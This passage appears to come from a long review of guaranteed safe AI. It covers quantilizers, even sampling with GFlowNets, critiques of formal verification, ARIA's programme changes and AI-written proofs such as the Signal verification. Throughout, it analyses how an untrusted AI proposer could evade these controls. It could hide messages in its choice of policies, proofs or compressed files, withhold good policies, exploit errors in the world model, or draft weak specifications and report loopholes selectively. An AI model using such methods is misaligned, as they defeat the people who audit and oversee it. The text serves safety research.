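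How a quantilizer handles ties matters because the choice left to the proposer is mostly between equally good actions. Some earlier definitions of a quantilizer needed an arbitrary rule to choose between tied actions at the threshold, and an untrusted proposer could exploit that rule. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines a quantilizer without such a rule, by sharing the probability among tied actions in proportion to the trusted distribution. If all 1,024 schedules are equally good, this quantilizer samples from the trusted distribution, and the proposer has no choice left.

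The difficulty is where to get that distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on AI systems that are part of the world they act on, compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe although nobody has inspected the apples. The essay leaves open where trusted distributions come from.

In guaranteed safe AI, the quantilizer's trusted distribution would be a uniform distribution over the certified set, but 900 of the 1,024 policies in that set may be bad. Sampling from what human engineers would do is safer, but a quantilizer never picks an action that has zero probability in its trusted distribution. If only a superhuman search could have found policy B, a quantilizer based on the engineers would never choose it.

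Taylor's method also does badly when an AI makes many choices in succession, because the factors can multiply. If the battery picks from the better half of its options every day, a plan that needs ten particular choices in a row can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times more likely. Picking once from the better half of all ten-day plans keeps the factor at 2. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to decisions with many steps, in models with a finite number of states and actions. Its algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. But electricity grids have so many states that even a polynomial algorithm may be too slow.

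### The price of leaking less

In reply to Dalrymple's plan to sample nearly evenly, a participant in the self-driving car discussion expected the computing time to grow as the leakage approaches zero, typically by a factor like log(1/ε), where ε is the leakage that people will accept. The participant thought that about a bit per sentence might be feasible in practice. A text of 1,000 sentences would then leak about 1,000 bits, so people could rule out a hidden gigabyte but not a much smaller message.

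The pessimistic estimate of a bit per sentence seems to come from the participant's sense of what is practical, since the formula alone doesn't explain it. Cutting the leakage from a thousandth of a bit to a millionth only doubles log(1/ε). Zero leakage would take infinite time, but very small leakage might be feasible if the rest of the calculation is.

Whether a bit per sentence is good enough depends on the threat. At that rate, an AI would need 8 billion sentences to smuggle out a gigabyte, so it couldn't copy itself this way. But 1,000 sentences could carry 1,000 bits, enough for an instruction of about 20 words to an accomplice. Under Dalrymple's allowance of 2 bits a day, sending that much would take 500 days.

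Limits on optimisation can also make an AI less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers making agents optimise less strongly, on the theory that an AI has to search harder to find ways of cheating than to find the intended behaviour. It concludes that this would restrict all of an agent's planning and would probably not be worth the lost performance. It describes training agents to consider only a short period ahead, which resembles Dalrymple's timer, as more promising. The objection to weaker optimisation concerns ordinary agents whose designers want the best performance. Sampling among certified policies that perform equally well should reduce performance much less, since the operator gives up only the choice between them.

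### Proofs and experiments on even sampling

Dalrymple wrote that he had not worked out all the details of his bound on the KL divergence. Researchers have since proved related but weaker results about GFlowNets. *Analyzing GFlowNets* (2024) proves bounds on the total variation distance between the distribution a GFlowNet learns and the one it should have learned. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. With a total variation distance of 0.01, the one-in-a-million signal could still happen slightly more than 1% of the time.

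The same work shows that early errors do more harm than late ones, and that a single error can spread and severely distort the result. In the battery example, if the first junction sends all its water to midnight, 768 of the 1,024 litres end up in the wrong place. If one of the last junctions sends all its water one way, only one litre does. A hostile proposer would therefore need to bias only one early decision. According to the same work, common ways of evaluating GFlowNets are also unreliable.

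GFlowNets can fail to sample evenly without any hostility. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) reports that the networks often get stuck on the first good solutions they find and need long training to discover others. It adds a second GFlowNet that explores where the first has a high training error. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) describes a method that favours valuable options the network has rarely visited. The paper includes a proof that this method prevents the standard GFlowNet's collapse onto a few solutions. On tasks such as finding peptides, the method often identified varied, high-reward solutions much faster than earlier methods.

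These methods should make sampling more even, but a faster search for varied solutions doesn't provide a certified upper limit on the remaining bias. If a network samples evenly from only four of the 1,024 schedules, its divergence from an even draw over all of them is 8 bits. An operator who sees only the schedules can't tell whether this comes from a training failure or a deliberate message.

Dalrymple would also accept a statistical estimate of the divergence instead of a full proof. An estimate could catch large biases, but ruling out rare events takes a lot of data. If 3,000 independent draws never produce the signal, an operator can be 95% confident that its probability is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million draws.

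Quantilizers also lack an established training method, and one commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training them an open problem. A simple approximation is to sample many actions from a trusted model and choose at random among the best few, but this only works if people have a trusted model.

Dalrymple also hoped to fund an experiment by the end of 2025 in the style of the "sleeper agents" work, in which researchers deliberately train a hidden behaviour into a model and then test whether further training removes it. Applied to GFlowNets, such a test would start with a model that hides messages in its designs and measure how many bits still get through after training. Even a good result would not guarantee safety, as the critic of complexity penalties observed. It would show only that nobody had yet found a way in which the method was unsafe.

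## 2024 to 2025: objections that the proof permits too much or too little

Restricting the proposer's choice achieves little if the certificate is unreliable, and in 2024 and 2025 critics argued that it usually would be. They expected that any gate strict enough to support a proof would block most useful actions, and that any looser gate would let through actions nobody could prove safe.

### A provable gate for a self-driving car

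The post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* proposes letting an untrusted neural network drive while simple, proven code blocks any action that breaks the rules. One commenter, who called this the main point of disagreement, argued that the code would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or allow actions that nobody would manage to prove safe.

The post's author replied that most of the rules are easy to check. They come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put forward as minimum requirements for every self-driving car. One rule concerns pedestrians. If the car sped up for its whole reaction time and only then braked, it would still have to stop at least 50 centimetres short of them. So the car has to keep a distance of at least

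d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) + 0.5

metres, where v is its speed, ρ its reaction time, a its greatest acceleration and b its braking rate. At 36 km/h (10 metres per second), with a reaction time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking at 6 m/s², the distance is 15.8 metres. The gate needs only a speed and a distance to check this.

The author thought that a car staying in its lane needs little more than a speed limit of this kind, that lane changes follow a simple distance formula, and that right of way is easy once the car has recognised the situation. Two rules are harder. One requires caution where visibility is poor, so it depends on how uncertain the sensors are. The hardest requires a car to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing if it can do so without causing another, so the gate would have to predict what everyone nearby will do. The author pointed out that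 the guarantee that the car won't be at fault doesn't depend on this rule.

But this rule matters most if the driving AI is hostile. An AI that wanted a crash could obey all the other rules, wait for someone else's mistake and then not swerve, and its car would never be at fault.

The choice of b raises the same dilemma. Suppose the road is icy and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². It now needs 25.9 metres to stop, and if the gate still assumes 6 m/s², a car that keeps the proven distance can hit the pedestrian at about 27 km/h. If the gate always assumes 3 m/s², a car with somebody 6.25 metres ahead must slow from 18 km/h to 13 km/h, even in dry weather. Measuring the road's grip would recover most of the lost speed, but the proof would then depend on the measurement.

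A commenter whom the author calls Oliver objected that the proof holds only in "an extremely simplified toy world" where pedestrians follow the rules too. The post had originally claimed that cars obeying the rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. After the exchange, the author changed "have" to "cause". The author argued that a system that had to prevent all damage in any situation involving it would need enough power to control everybody else.

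Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, made a more general objection, writing that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved" because the proof would need a perfect measure of what the system doesn't know. For example, companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport, and nobody can predict the paths of toddlers or kangaroos. The post's author agreed with the general claim but thought it did not rule out the narrower goal of not causing accidents. Dietterich suggested speaking of provable safety "modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers shrink the assumptions. The author added that phrase to the post's title.

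Even a perfect gate on speed and distance would leave the AI free to do a great deal, such as carry a bomb across a city. Another commenter listed ten ways criminals could misuse such cars, including murder for hire and blocking roads for extortion. The author thought that the driving rules already excluded some of these and that separate systems should handle others, such as delivering explosives.

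### Dickson's argument from physical systems

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs work on symbols, while the dangers people worry about are physical. His first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to prove that the landing software would not fail because of bugs. The proof did not cover the physical descent, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so eliminating software failures would only cut the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

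A proof about a physical outcome requires a model of the physical process, and Dickson thinks people cannot build one for most serious AI threats. He considers a machine that makes DNA to order. In his view, precisely predicting how a new virus would affect somebody would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life was close to the limit of what anyone could do.

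A model also needs data about the starting state. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a complete map of one brain at one moment would take 1.4 million petabytes.

Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but sees much less evidence that it will help with models and measurements. Human experts have already put millions of hours into these fields, so he doubts that AI systems of human ability would transform them quickly. A superintelligence might, but then the method would arrive too late.

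Dickson's last objection is that, while anyone can check a mathematical proof, a proof about a DNA synthesiser describes only its design. The buyer has no simple way to confirm that the actual machine matches the design and has no manufacturing defect or hidden back door. He concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspections. He still expects formal methods to make cars and drones safer by verifying the approximate models the vehicles carry on board.

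A commenter under Dickson's post complained that he had attacked a stronger proposal than the one people had made. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which doesn't require a proof that any given sequence is harmless. In a comment on a later post, Omohundro described a version in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the machine makes only those. A short program can check a sequence against the list. This version avoids Dickson's modelling problem by restricting more, since researchers can't make a harmless new sequence until it is on the list.

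### Ammann's reply

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the May 2024 paper who later became director of ARIA's programme, answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She claimed only that the approach deserved serious investment, not that it would succeed or deal with every risk from AI.

Her main answer is that a model can be true without being exact. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" is true whether the temperature is 20 or 45. Engineers call a model made of such statements a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that could really happen and for some things that couldn't. It needs much less data than an exact model because it doesn't have to start from the precise state of the world.

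For the virus, this means replacing Dickson's question with a simpler one, whether the virus can enter a human cell. People would model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch about 100 nanometres in radius, rather than simulate a body. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann thinks a full defence system built on this test is still beyond current abilities.

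She expects the approach to work best where the science is solid and the dynamics aren't chaotic, as in electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. On Dickson's last point, she suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to one particular system. These can show that nobody has swapped the certificate, but finding a manufacturing defect would still require an inspection.

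Ammann also takes up the objection that an AI could hide dangerous effects in a plan that passes verification. She repeats two of Dalrymple's remedies, which are to prove that only one solution exists and, where that is too hard, to limit the information in the AI's choice. Other people's objections, and most of her answers, treat model error and the AI's freedom to choose as separate problems.

### Model errors and the choice of policy

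An error in the world model is much more dangerous if somebody chooses the policy with the error in mind. Rowhammer, an attack mentioned in the discussion of the self-driving car, is an example. In some memory chips, reading the same rows of cells very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows. A proof that treats memory as perfectly reliable is therefore slightly wrong, but this almost never matters for ordinary programs, which have no reason to read memory that way. An attacker can write a program that does, and it would still pass the same proof.

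Other equipment can pose the same problem as the battery. Suppose the world model assumes that a buried cable can carry full power for an hour, but a weak joint fails after 40 minutes. Only 100 of a million certified policies ever run the cable at full power for more than 40 minutes.

| Who or what chooses the policy | Chance of choosing one that breaks the joint |
|---|---|
| An even random draw | 1 in 10,000 |
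| A draw that makes no policy more than twice as likely as an even one would | At most 2 in 10,000 |
| A proposer seeking the highest income, if long discharges pay best | 100% |
| A hostile proposer that knows about the joint | 100% |

The failure in the third row can happen even if the AI isn't hostile. The model overstates what the cable can do, so policies that rely on the cable look better than they are, and a search for the best-looking policy finds them. The effect grows with the number of policies searched. If a million policies are equally good and the model misjudges each one's chance of meeting the cost target by about 1 percentage point, independently and in either direction, the one that looks best will typically look almost 5 points better than it is. Capping the score weakens this effect, because looking better than the cap doesn't raise a policy's score.

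Random choice helps only if the model's error affects few of the certified policies. If the model leaves out ice storms and every policy fails in an ice storm, it makes no difference who chooses the policy.

The proposer's choice also changes the meaning of ε, the chance that the world model goes wrong at any one step. Dalrymple and colleagues use ε to work out how far people can rely on a proof in reality. Their formula holds against a hostile proposer only if ε covers every situation that a certified policy could bring about, but engineers would normally estimate ε from past operation. If operators have rarely run the cable at full power for an hour, they might have recorded one model error in a million hours. A policy that runs it that way every evening would break the joint on the first night.

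In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a podcast interview, Ammann gives a related reason why testing cannot be enough. A powerful AI system will probably push the world into unforeseen conditions because it changes so much. A world model fitted to data from before the system arrived has the same weakness. She also compares AI with bridges. In the 1870s, she says, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years, whereas engineers can now state precise and tiny probabilities of collapse. The comparison is encouraging about models, but an untrusted AI, unlike a bridge designer, might search through a million plans for one that exploits a mistake in the model.

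### How far the answers reach

Credal sets are the strongest of the programmes' answers, because a guarantee that covers every model in the set holds no matter who chooses the policy. If one model in the set has the joint failing after 35 minutes, none of the 100 dangerous policies gets a certificate. The drawback is that a cable carrying 120 megawatts can deliver only 70 megawatt-hours at a stretch instead of 120. The guarantee also doesn't cover models outside the set. If corrosion means that the joint really fails after 30 minutes, a proposer that knows this can submit a policy with a 34-minute discharge and have it certified. People could widen the set to include ever weaker joints, but eventually no policy that used the cable would pass.

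The commenter's dilemma about cars therefore depends on how wide the credal set must be, which varies by field. Engineers can test a cable and set a reasonable lower bound on its capacity. Widening the set works less well where the model can't distinguish safe cases from dangerous ones. If it can't distinguish sound code from code with a well-hidden flaw, a cautious version has to reject both.

Auditing looks for the errors directly. It is good at catching omissions that somebody can think of, such as the missing variable for air quality, but less likely to catch one wrong figure among thousands. The auditors have to find every error that a policy could exploit, while the proposer needs to find only one. The proposer also needs the world model to prove anything about it, so it can compare the model with whatever else it knows about cables.

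Ammann wants narrow AI assistants to help the auditors but not to take over the modelling completely, because that would expose people to the assistants' mistakes or deliberate sabotage. This keeps the audit trustworthy but limits it to the speed at which people can read.

Runtime monitoring catches errors that the audit missed, if they show up before they do damage. A sensor might show after 15 minutes that the joint is heating faster than predicted, and the backup controller could then reduce the load. If the joint has no sensor, the first sign of the error is the failure itself. A random policy would run into both kinds of error, but a hostile proposer could choose only the kind that gives no warning.

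The harm from a late warning also varies. Ammann's example of a good approximation is a table tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that uses three extra springs to model the soft rubber of the bat. The approximation has no certified margin of error, but a monitor could detect when the real ball departs from it and switch to a backup controller. If the monitor is slow, the robot loses a point, whereas a similar delay on a power grid might leave a city without electricity.

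One critic who commented on Ammann's post thought monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless" for anyone who really had a guarantee. This is too strong, because the proof holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is. But the objection does show that the word "guaranteed" overstates what the method offers. Another commenter, who works on guaranteed safe AI, thought the name a misnomer because they saw the approach as a few slices of Swiss cheese, meaning one imperfect layer of protection among several.

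### The reception of the May 2024 paper

The critic who called monitoring pointless had attended the workshop where the paper was drafted and had been offered co-authorship. This critic called the agenda "vaporware", wanted to see a demonstration, and complained that its advocates talk about well-understood, closed fields when asked whether it is feasible, but about current or near-future AI in general when asked why it matters. Another participant answered that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA and others were already funding projects that would test it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds was milder in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He likes formal verification and favours a mixture of approaches, but says many papers greatly overstate what formal verification can do.

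Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, was more favourable. He called the framework "a clear conceptual advance" on testing a model and then trying to train away its bad behaviour, and he liked the idea that the public could debate which risks to accept. He could see clearly how it would apply to self-driving cars and household robots. He saw the world model and the safety specification as large open problems for general-purpose AI, and he thought even the best current attempt could not ensure that nothing major would go wrong.

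A comment under Ammann's post comes closer to the issue of who picks among the plans that pass than Labenz's praise or the demand for a demonstration, neither of which addresses it. Ammann had written that the approach is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could model and exploit human psychology. The commenter asked how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach would cover if the real plan was to use such systems only where people can prove that a solution is both correct and unique.

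The answer depends on how much people are willing to decide in advance. Some tasks, such as calculating next year's total demand from a fixed set of figures, have one right answer. Operating a battery has one only after people have added enough rules to break every tie. When only one policy is permitted, the proposer can't favour a policy because it relies on the weak point, but the rules might still select a policy that does. If an operator broke ties by choosing the policy with the highest modelled income, the rules would select the long discharges, and the proof of uniqueness would still be valid.

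## 2025 to 2026: ARIA's change of plan and AI-written proofs

While critics and supporters argued over whether anyone could write good enough models and specifications, ARIA changed what it was funding. It had offered a single £18 million grant for the whole machine learning area, with applications due on 1 October 2025. It cancelled the area after funding a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

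Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same trend. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills he had wanted a specialist team to develop. He told colleagues he would probably pick none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

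The £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, went instead to the tools for writing specifications and checking proofs.

Dalrymple's bet was a good one for finding proofs, as the results below show, but it does less for choosing among policies. AI companies earn money from models that find one good answer, so they have much less reason to build models that sample evenly from thousands of equally good answers. Such sampling was one of Dalrymple's remedies for hidden messages, but the new version of the programme's thesis, which Ammann published in May 2026, does not mention it.

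### A gatekeeper that few would have to use

The first thesis was written in the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Ammann's second reason for the change is that she now considers a timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to AI that operates without a gatekeeper.

ARIA is blunter on its programme page. It had planned to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. The plan made sense as long as developers might decide not to release models that could do serious harm, a hypothesis that ARIA says the pace of progress has falsified.

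The change weakens several of the earlier remedies. Dalrymple had suggested limiting a boxed AI to leaking perhaps 2 bits a day through its choice of policy. A chat reply of 200 words carries about 10,000 bits, as much as that limit would allow in nearly 14 years. If anyone can talk to the same model, limiting what it could hide in a battery controller achieves very little. The limit still makes sense for a future system that people keep in a box, but ARIA is no longer planning around one.

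### Cybersecurity first

Early in 2026 ARIA dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications, such as electricity grids. Existing projects could run to their planned end, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. Energy dispatch is still on her list of possible applications, but cybersecurity comes first.

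Dalrymple had already given his reasons in the November interview. He said that if AI is going to change society sooner, the programme has to have an effect sooner, and that results come faster in information technology than in physical industries. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems or radar sites. Many of these connections used to run over dedicated wires and now run over the internet.

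ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals also argues that proofs could prevent some cyberattacks. Attackers succeed by finding an input that makes a program do something its designers did not intend. If people can specify everything the program may do and prove that it does nothing else, no such input exists. The argument covers only attacks that work by sending data to a machine, which ARIA estimates account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. It does not cover tricking an employee, tampering with a supplier or measuring a chip's physical emissions.

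Because a specification or its assumptions may be wrong, the call also provides for a "red team", an independent group that tries to break what the other teams have proved. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component while the red team watches. The red team then attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and agreeing on the next target.

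By late November 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Its programme page described their aims but no results, which is unsurprising because they could start no earlier than 1 September. ARIA also had a smaller call open, with decisions on the latest batch due on 30 November, and warned that it might fund nobody in a given round.

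### What happened to the vote and the bargain

In the first thesis, stakeholders would make the final decision on every deployment at a sociotechnical gate. The 2026 thesis describes no such vote. Ammann asks instead which institutions could keep verified systems accountable and open to challenge once people are using them, and how one organisation can trust another's proof without seeing its secrets.

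Bargaining is still part of the plan, but at an earlier stage. In the Open Agency Architecture, a bargaining solver picked the policy. Ammann wants to use bargaining methods to combine people's views on acceptable risks and trade-offs, so that the specification is legitimate before any search begins. ARIA funded six teams for this strand. Markus Brill's team at the University of Warwick studies how to aggregate preferences about safety, and Aviv Ovadya's at the AI & Democracy Foundation works on specifications produced by public deliberation. ARIA still listed the strand in September 2026.

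Bargaining at this earlier stage gives the battery's stakeholders less control. Even if they agreed on a blackout limit of 1 in 50,000, B and D would both pass, and the stakeholders would have no say over which one the proposer submits. They could also bargain over other requirements, but they would have to think of those beforehand.

Ammann is also interested in bargains where people's preferences are only partly known, as they are in most real cases. The earlier example assumed that the supplier valued B at exactly 6. If the true figure is 4, B alone leaves the supplier below its baseline of 4.5, and the Nash solution becomes a lottery that runs B with a probability of 82.5% and C, with its diesel plant, otherwise. An error of two points in one party's score is enough to bring back a chance of diesel fumes, so a bargain that ignores the uncertainty isn't very reliable.

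Much of this hardly arises for the cybersecurity projects. ARIA agrees each target with the team and relies on a network of infrastructure operators and security specialists to get the specifications right. That is reasonable for a firewall, because almost nobody wants intruders in a water system, but it would be a poor way to decide who should have to smell diesel in the evenings.

### People audit the specification

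Ammann plans for fleets of AI agents to write programs and proofs far faster than anyone could read them. Agents would also help write the specifications and world models, and people would audit the specifications and their assumptions. She wants interfaces that translate between a plain requirement and its formal version, and that look for odd cases a specification permits. Such an interface might show the battery's operator that the blackout limit allows a policy that burns diesel every winter evening.

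In the Open Agency Architecture, people recorded preferences, compared policies and voted. Now they decide what counts as acceptable and accept what passes. The AI's choices have changed too. The 2024 proposer chose one policy from the certified set, whereas an agent that drafts the specification can influence which policies are in the set. It could, for instance, leave air quality out of the world model, and someone reading the draft line by line would find that omission harder to notice than an incorrect line.

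An agent that looks for odd cases can similarly choose which ones to report. If a specification has 50 loopholes and the agent reports ten, the people who close those ten may believe they have finished. To address this, Dalrymple proposed in 2024 to limit the models that help with specifications to roughly human ability. Ammann's thesis does not repeat that limit, although her 2025 reply to critics warned against handing the modelling over to AI completely.

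The approach assumes that agents can speed up the work without anyone trusting them blindly, but she concedes that the amount of leverage "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". She lists as an open question whether the programme can assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

Suppose a project would take people ten weeks to specify and 90 weeks to prove. Agents that made the proving 100 times faster would cut the total from 100 weeks to 10.9, without people having to trust the AI. Nearly all the remaining time would go on the specification, so even faster proofs would save almost nothing. Any further large gain would require trust in the AI. For example, if people could rely on the agents' drafts enough to halve the time they spend on the specification, the total would fall to 5.9 weeks.

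This is a significant retreat from the May 2024 paper, in which Dalrymple and his co-authors held that it does not matter how developers produced the AI. That claim still holds for an AI that only searches for proofs of a specification people wrote, but not for one that helps write the specification.

In the November interview, Dalrymple said the tools could improve the models themselves. ARIA will release the tools openly, so AI companies can train models on tasks such as proving a firewall correct. A model can't easily cheat a proof checker, because a proof must cover every case, whereas a model can pass a set of tests by handling only the cases tested. This is true when someone else writes the specification. If the model writes it, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write a weaker specification, and training could teach it to do so.

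### A record of what the search discarded

Ammann wants the toolkit to include a database that many agents can work on at once and that stores a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof. The database would also keep the dead ends and abandoned branches of the search and let people inspect where particular choices came from. This makes it directly relevant to the danger that a proposer finds a good policy and withholds it.

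If the proposer had certified policy B in March and then submitted C in April, the record would contain B, and an operator could ask why the agents had dropped it. The 2024 gatekeeper workflow gave the operator no chance to ask this.

The record contains only what agents write to it. In the planned design, each agent works on its own copy of the database and the copies are merged later, so an agent that wanted to hide B could leave it out. An operator who controls the machines could log everything the agents produce, but a capable model might recognise a promising policy and avoid it without ever writing it down. Independent agents would help for the same reason that several proposers would, though here too copies of one model may not be independent.

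The database also makes flaws in the checker more serious. ARIA expects AI systems to find any flaw in proof software because they search so persistently, and it invites teams to verify the software itself. With a single flaw that let it prove a false statement, an agent could certify any policy, including one that blacks out the grid every week.

ARIA requires its cybersecurity teams to publish all their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them. Dalrymple, however, had wanted to be able to keep certificates inside the box, because a proof can hide a message. If an AI can make one free yes-or-no choice in every 100 lines of a proof 6.5 million lines long, the published proof can carry a hidden message of 65,000 bits, more than 20 times the length of the Slammer worm. Openness is clearly worth more than secrecy for programs written by models that already talk to the public,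 but the balance would be different for the boxed superintelligence that Dalrymple had in mind.

### How well AI proves programs correct

Verification was slow before AI could help. By ARIA's figures, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, measures how far AI models have changed this. Vericoding means generating a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three programming or proof languages. A model receives only the specification and succeeds if the checker accepts its output. ARIA reports that off-the-shelf models succeeded on the following shares of the tasks.

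| Language | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

The failed proofs do no direct harm because the checker rejects them, but they make it easier for a proposer to withhold something without being noticed. When models fail nearly three-quarters of the Lean tasks despite trying to solve them, nobody can tell whether one more failure was deliberate. As success rates rise, an unexplained failure on an easy task will look more suspicious.

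These figures measure success at finding programs for specifications that somebody has already written. Even a score of 100% would not show how many of the 12,504 specifications a wrong or useless program could also satisfy. In a March 2026 paper that Ammann lists as background, S. K. Lahiri calls turning people's intentions into formal specifications a grand challenge for reliable coding with AI agents.

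### Useless programs that pass

Two examples from ARIA's own circle show how easily a sensible specification can let a useless program through.

In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter that promotes the call, Ammann praises a team that used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in the proof language Lean. Zlib is a compression library found in nearly every computer, and the team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns exactly the original. This important property rules out every bug that corrupts data. But a program that only copies the file, without compressing it, has this property too. To exclude such a program, the specification would also need a condition on the size or format of the output.

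Even a condition on size would leave some choice. Formats like zlib's allow many compressed versions of the same file, all of which unpack correctly. A hostile author could write software that chooses among them according to a secret code, hiding a message in every file it compresses. A specification that fixed the exact output for each input would prevent this, but it would also rule out better compression methods.

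The other example, one of the sample targets in ARIA's call, is a private network's control program, which tells each device which others it may connect to. ARIA describes the program as distributing exactly the settings that the access policy requires, but the central condition in the sketch of the specification is that only authorised devices can reach one another. In a network with four authorised connections, a program that allowed none of them would meet this condition without distributing the required settings.

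| Specification | Sets of connections that pass | Choice left to the author |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised connections | 16, including none at all | 4 bits |
| Exactly the authorised connections | 1 | 0 bits |

Under the "only" version, a program that connects nobody counts as secure, and so does one that cuts off a single engineer. ARIA meant its sketch only as an illustration for applicants, and a team would probably notice a network that never worked. One engineer's missing connection would be much harder to spot, so a saboteur might well prefer it. People who audit specifications have to look for words like "only" and "at most", which state what a system must not do without requiring it to do anything useful.

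### The Signal proof

The most ambitious result so far came from outside ARIA. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Code system had verified the core of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The work took four weeks. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and AI models together turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote the proofs.

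The agents worked on the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that about 1.2 million lines of proof deal with the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million show that the program's instructions behave as the specifications require.

The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the machine, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. There are 250 lines of proof for each trusted line. At 100 lines an hour, a careful expert would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read the trusted part, and more than 30 years to read the whole proof. Ammann's thesis describes this division of labour, and on this evidence it works for an important program.

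According to Tom's Hardware, the agents helped write the trusted part too, drafting the definitions of how the processor, its memory and the operating system behave. These definitions play the same role as the battery's world model. If one is wrong, the proof doesn't establish how the real system behaves. The agents also picked out the 1% of the codebase that most needed human review. This saves people a great deal of time if the agents are honest, but it would let a dishonest agent decide what they see, as the battery's proposer does when it submits a single policy.

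The researchers tested whether their specifications could distinguish good code from bad. They put two old, fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. That is encouraging, but two trials can't settle much. Specifications that missed half of all such bugs would still catch both a quarter of the time. The bugs were also already known, whereas a hostile author would look for ones that the specifications miss.

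The proof's makers openly acknowledge other limits. Libnanews reports that it covers one library on one type of system, takes the lowest-level cryptographic components as given, and does not certify the whole app or anyone's phone. Someone who controls a phone can still read the messages on its screen. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article on companies that build such verifiers, that verified applications may still behave in unexpected ways that let attackers in, because designers can't foresee everything that happens in real use.

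### From programs to policies

Much of the proposer's freedom in software is harmless, such as choosing the order in which a program adds up a column of figures, but some of it is not. For example, two programs might check an eight-letter password. One compares all eight letters before it answers. The other stops at the first wrong letter, so it takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters are right. Both always give the correct answer, so both meet a specification that covers only answers. With the first, an attacker may have to try up to 209 billion combinations of lower-case letters. With the second, an attacker who can measure the time precisely can find the letters one by one, in at most 208 attempts. A proposer acting to help a thief would submit the second program, with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

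Security engineers know about this trick and can add a rule that the program must always take the same amount of time. The diesel fumes from the battery are the same kind of problem. But security engineers have had decades to collect such tricks, most of which apply to every program of the same type, and nobody has a comparable list for AI systems that run a power grid.

Another reason the Signal result can't simply carry over to the battery is that people designed the processor and wrote a manual for it. Processor manuals leave gaps, and ARIA notes that they can run to hundreds of pages of prose whose ambiguities come to light when two implementations disagree. But engineers can settle an ambiguity by running the instruction on a real chip, thousands of times if necessary. The battery's world model has to include the weather, ageing cables and the habits of millions of customers, and no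 one can rerun a past winter to see what would have happened.

Red teams are less effective here for the same reason. An attacker can spend a week trying to break a real copy of a firewall, and if it breaks, the developers repair it. A red team may not black out a city to test a battery policy, so it would have to attack the policy in a simulation. If the simulation uses the same world model as the proof, it will have the same omissions.

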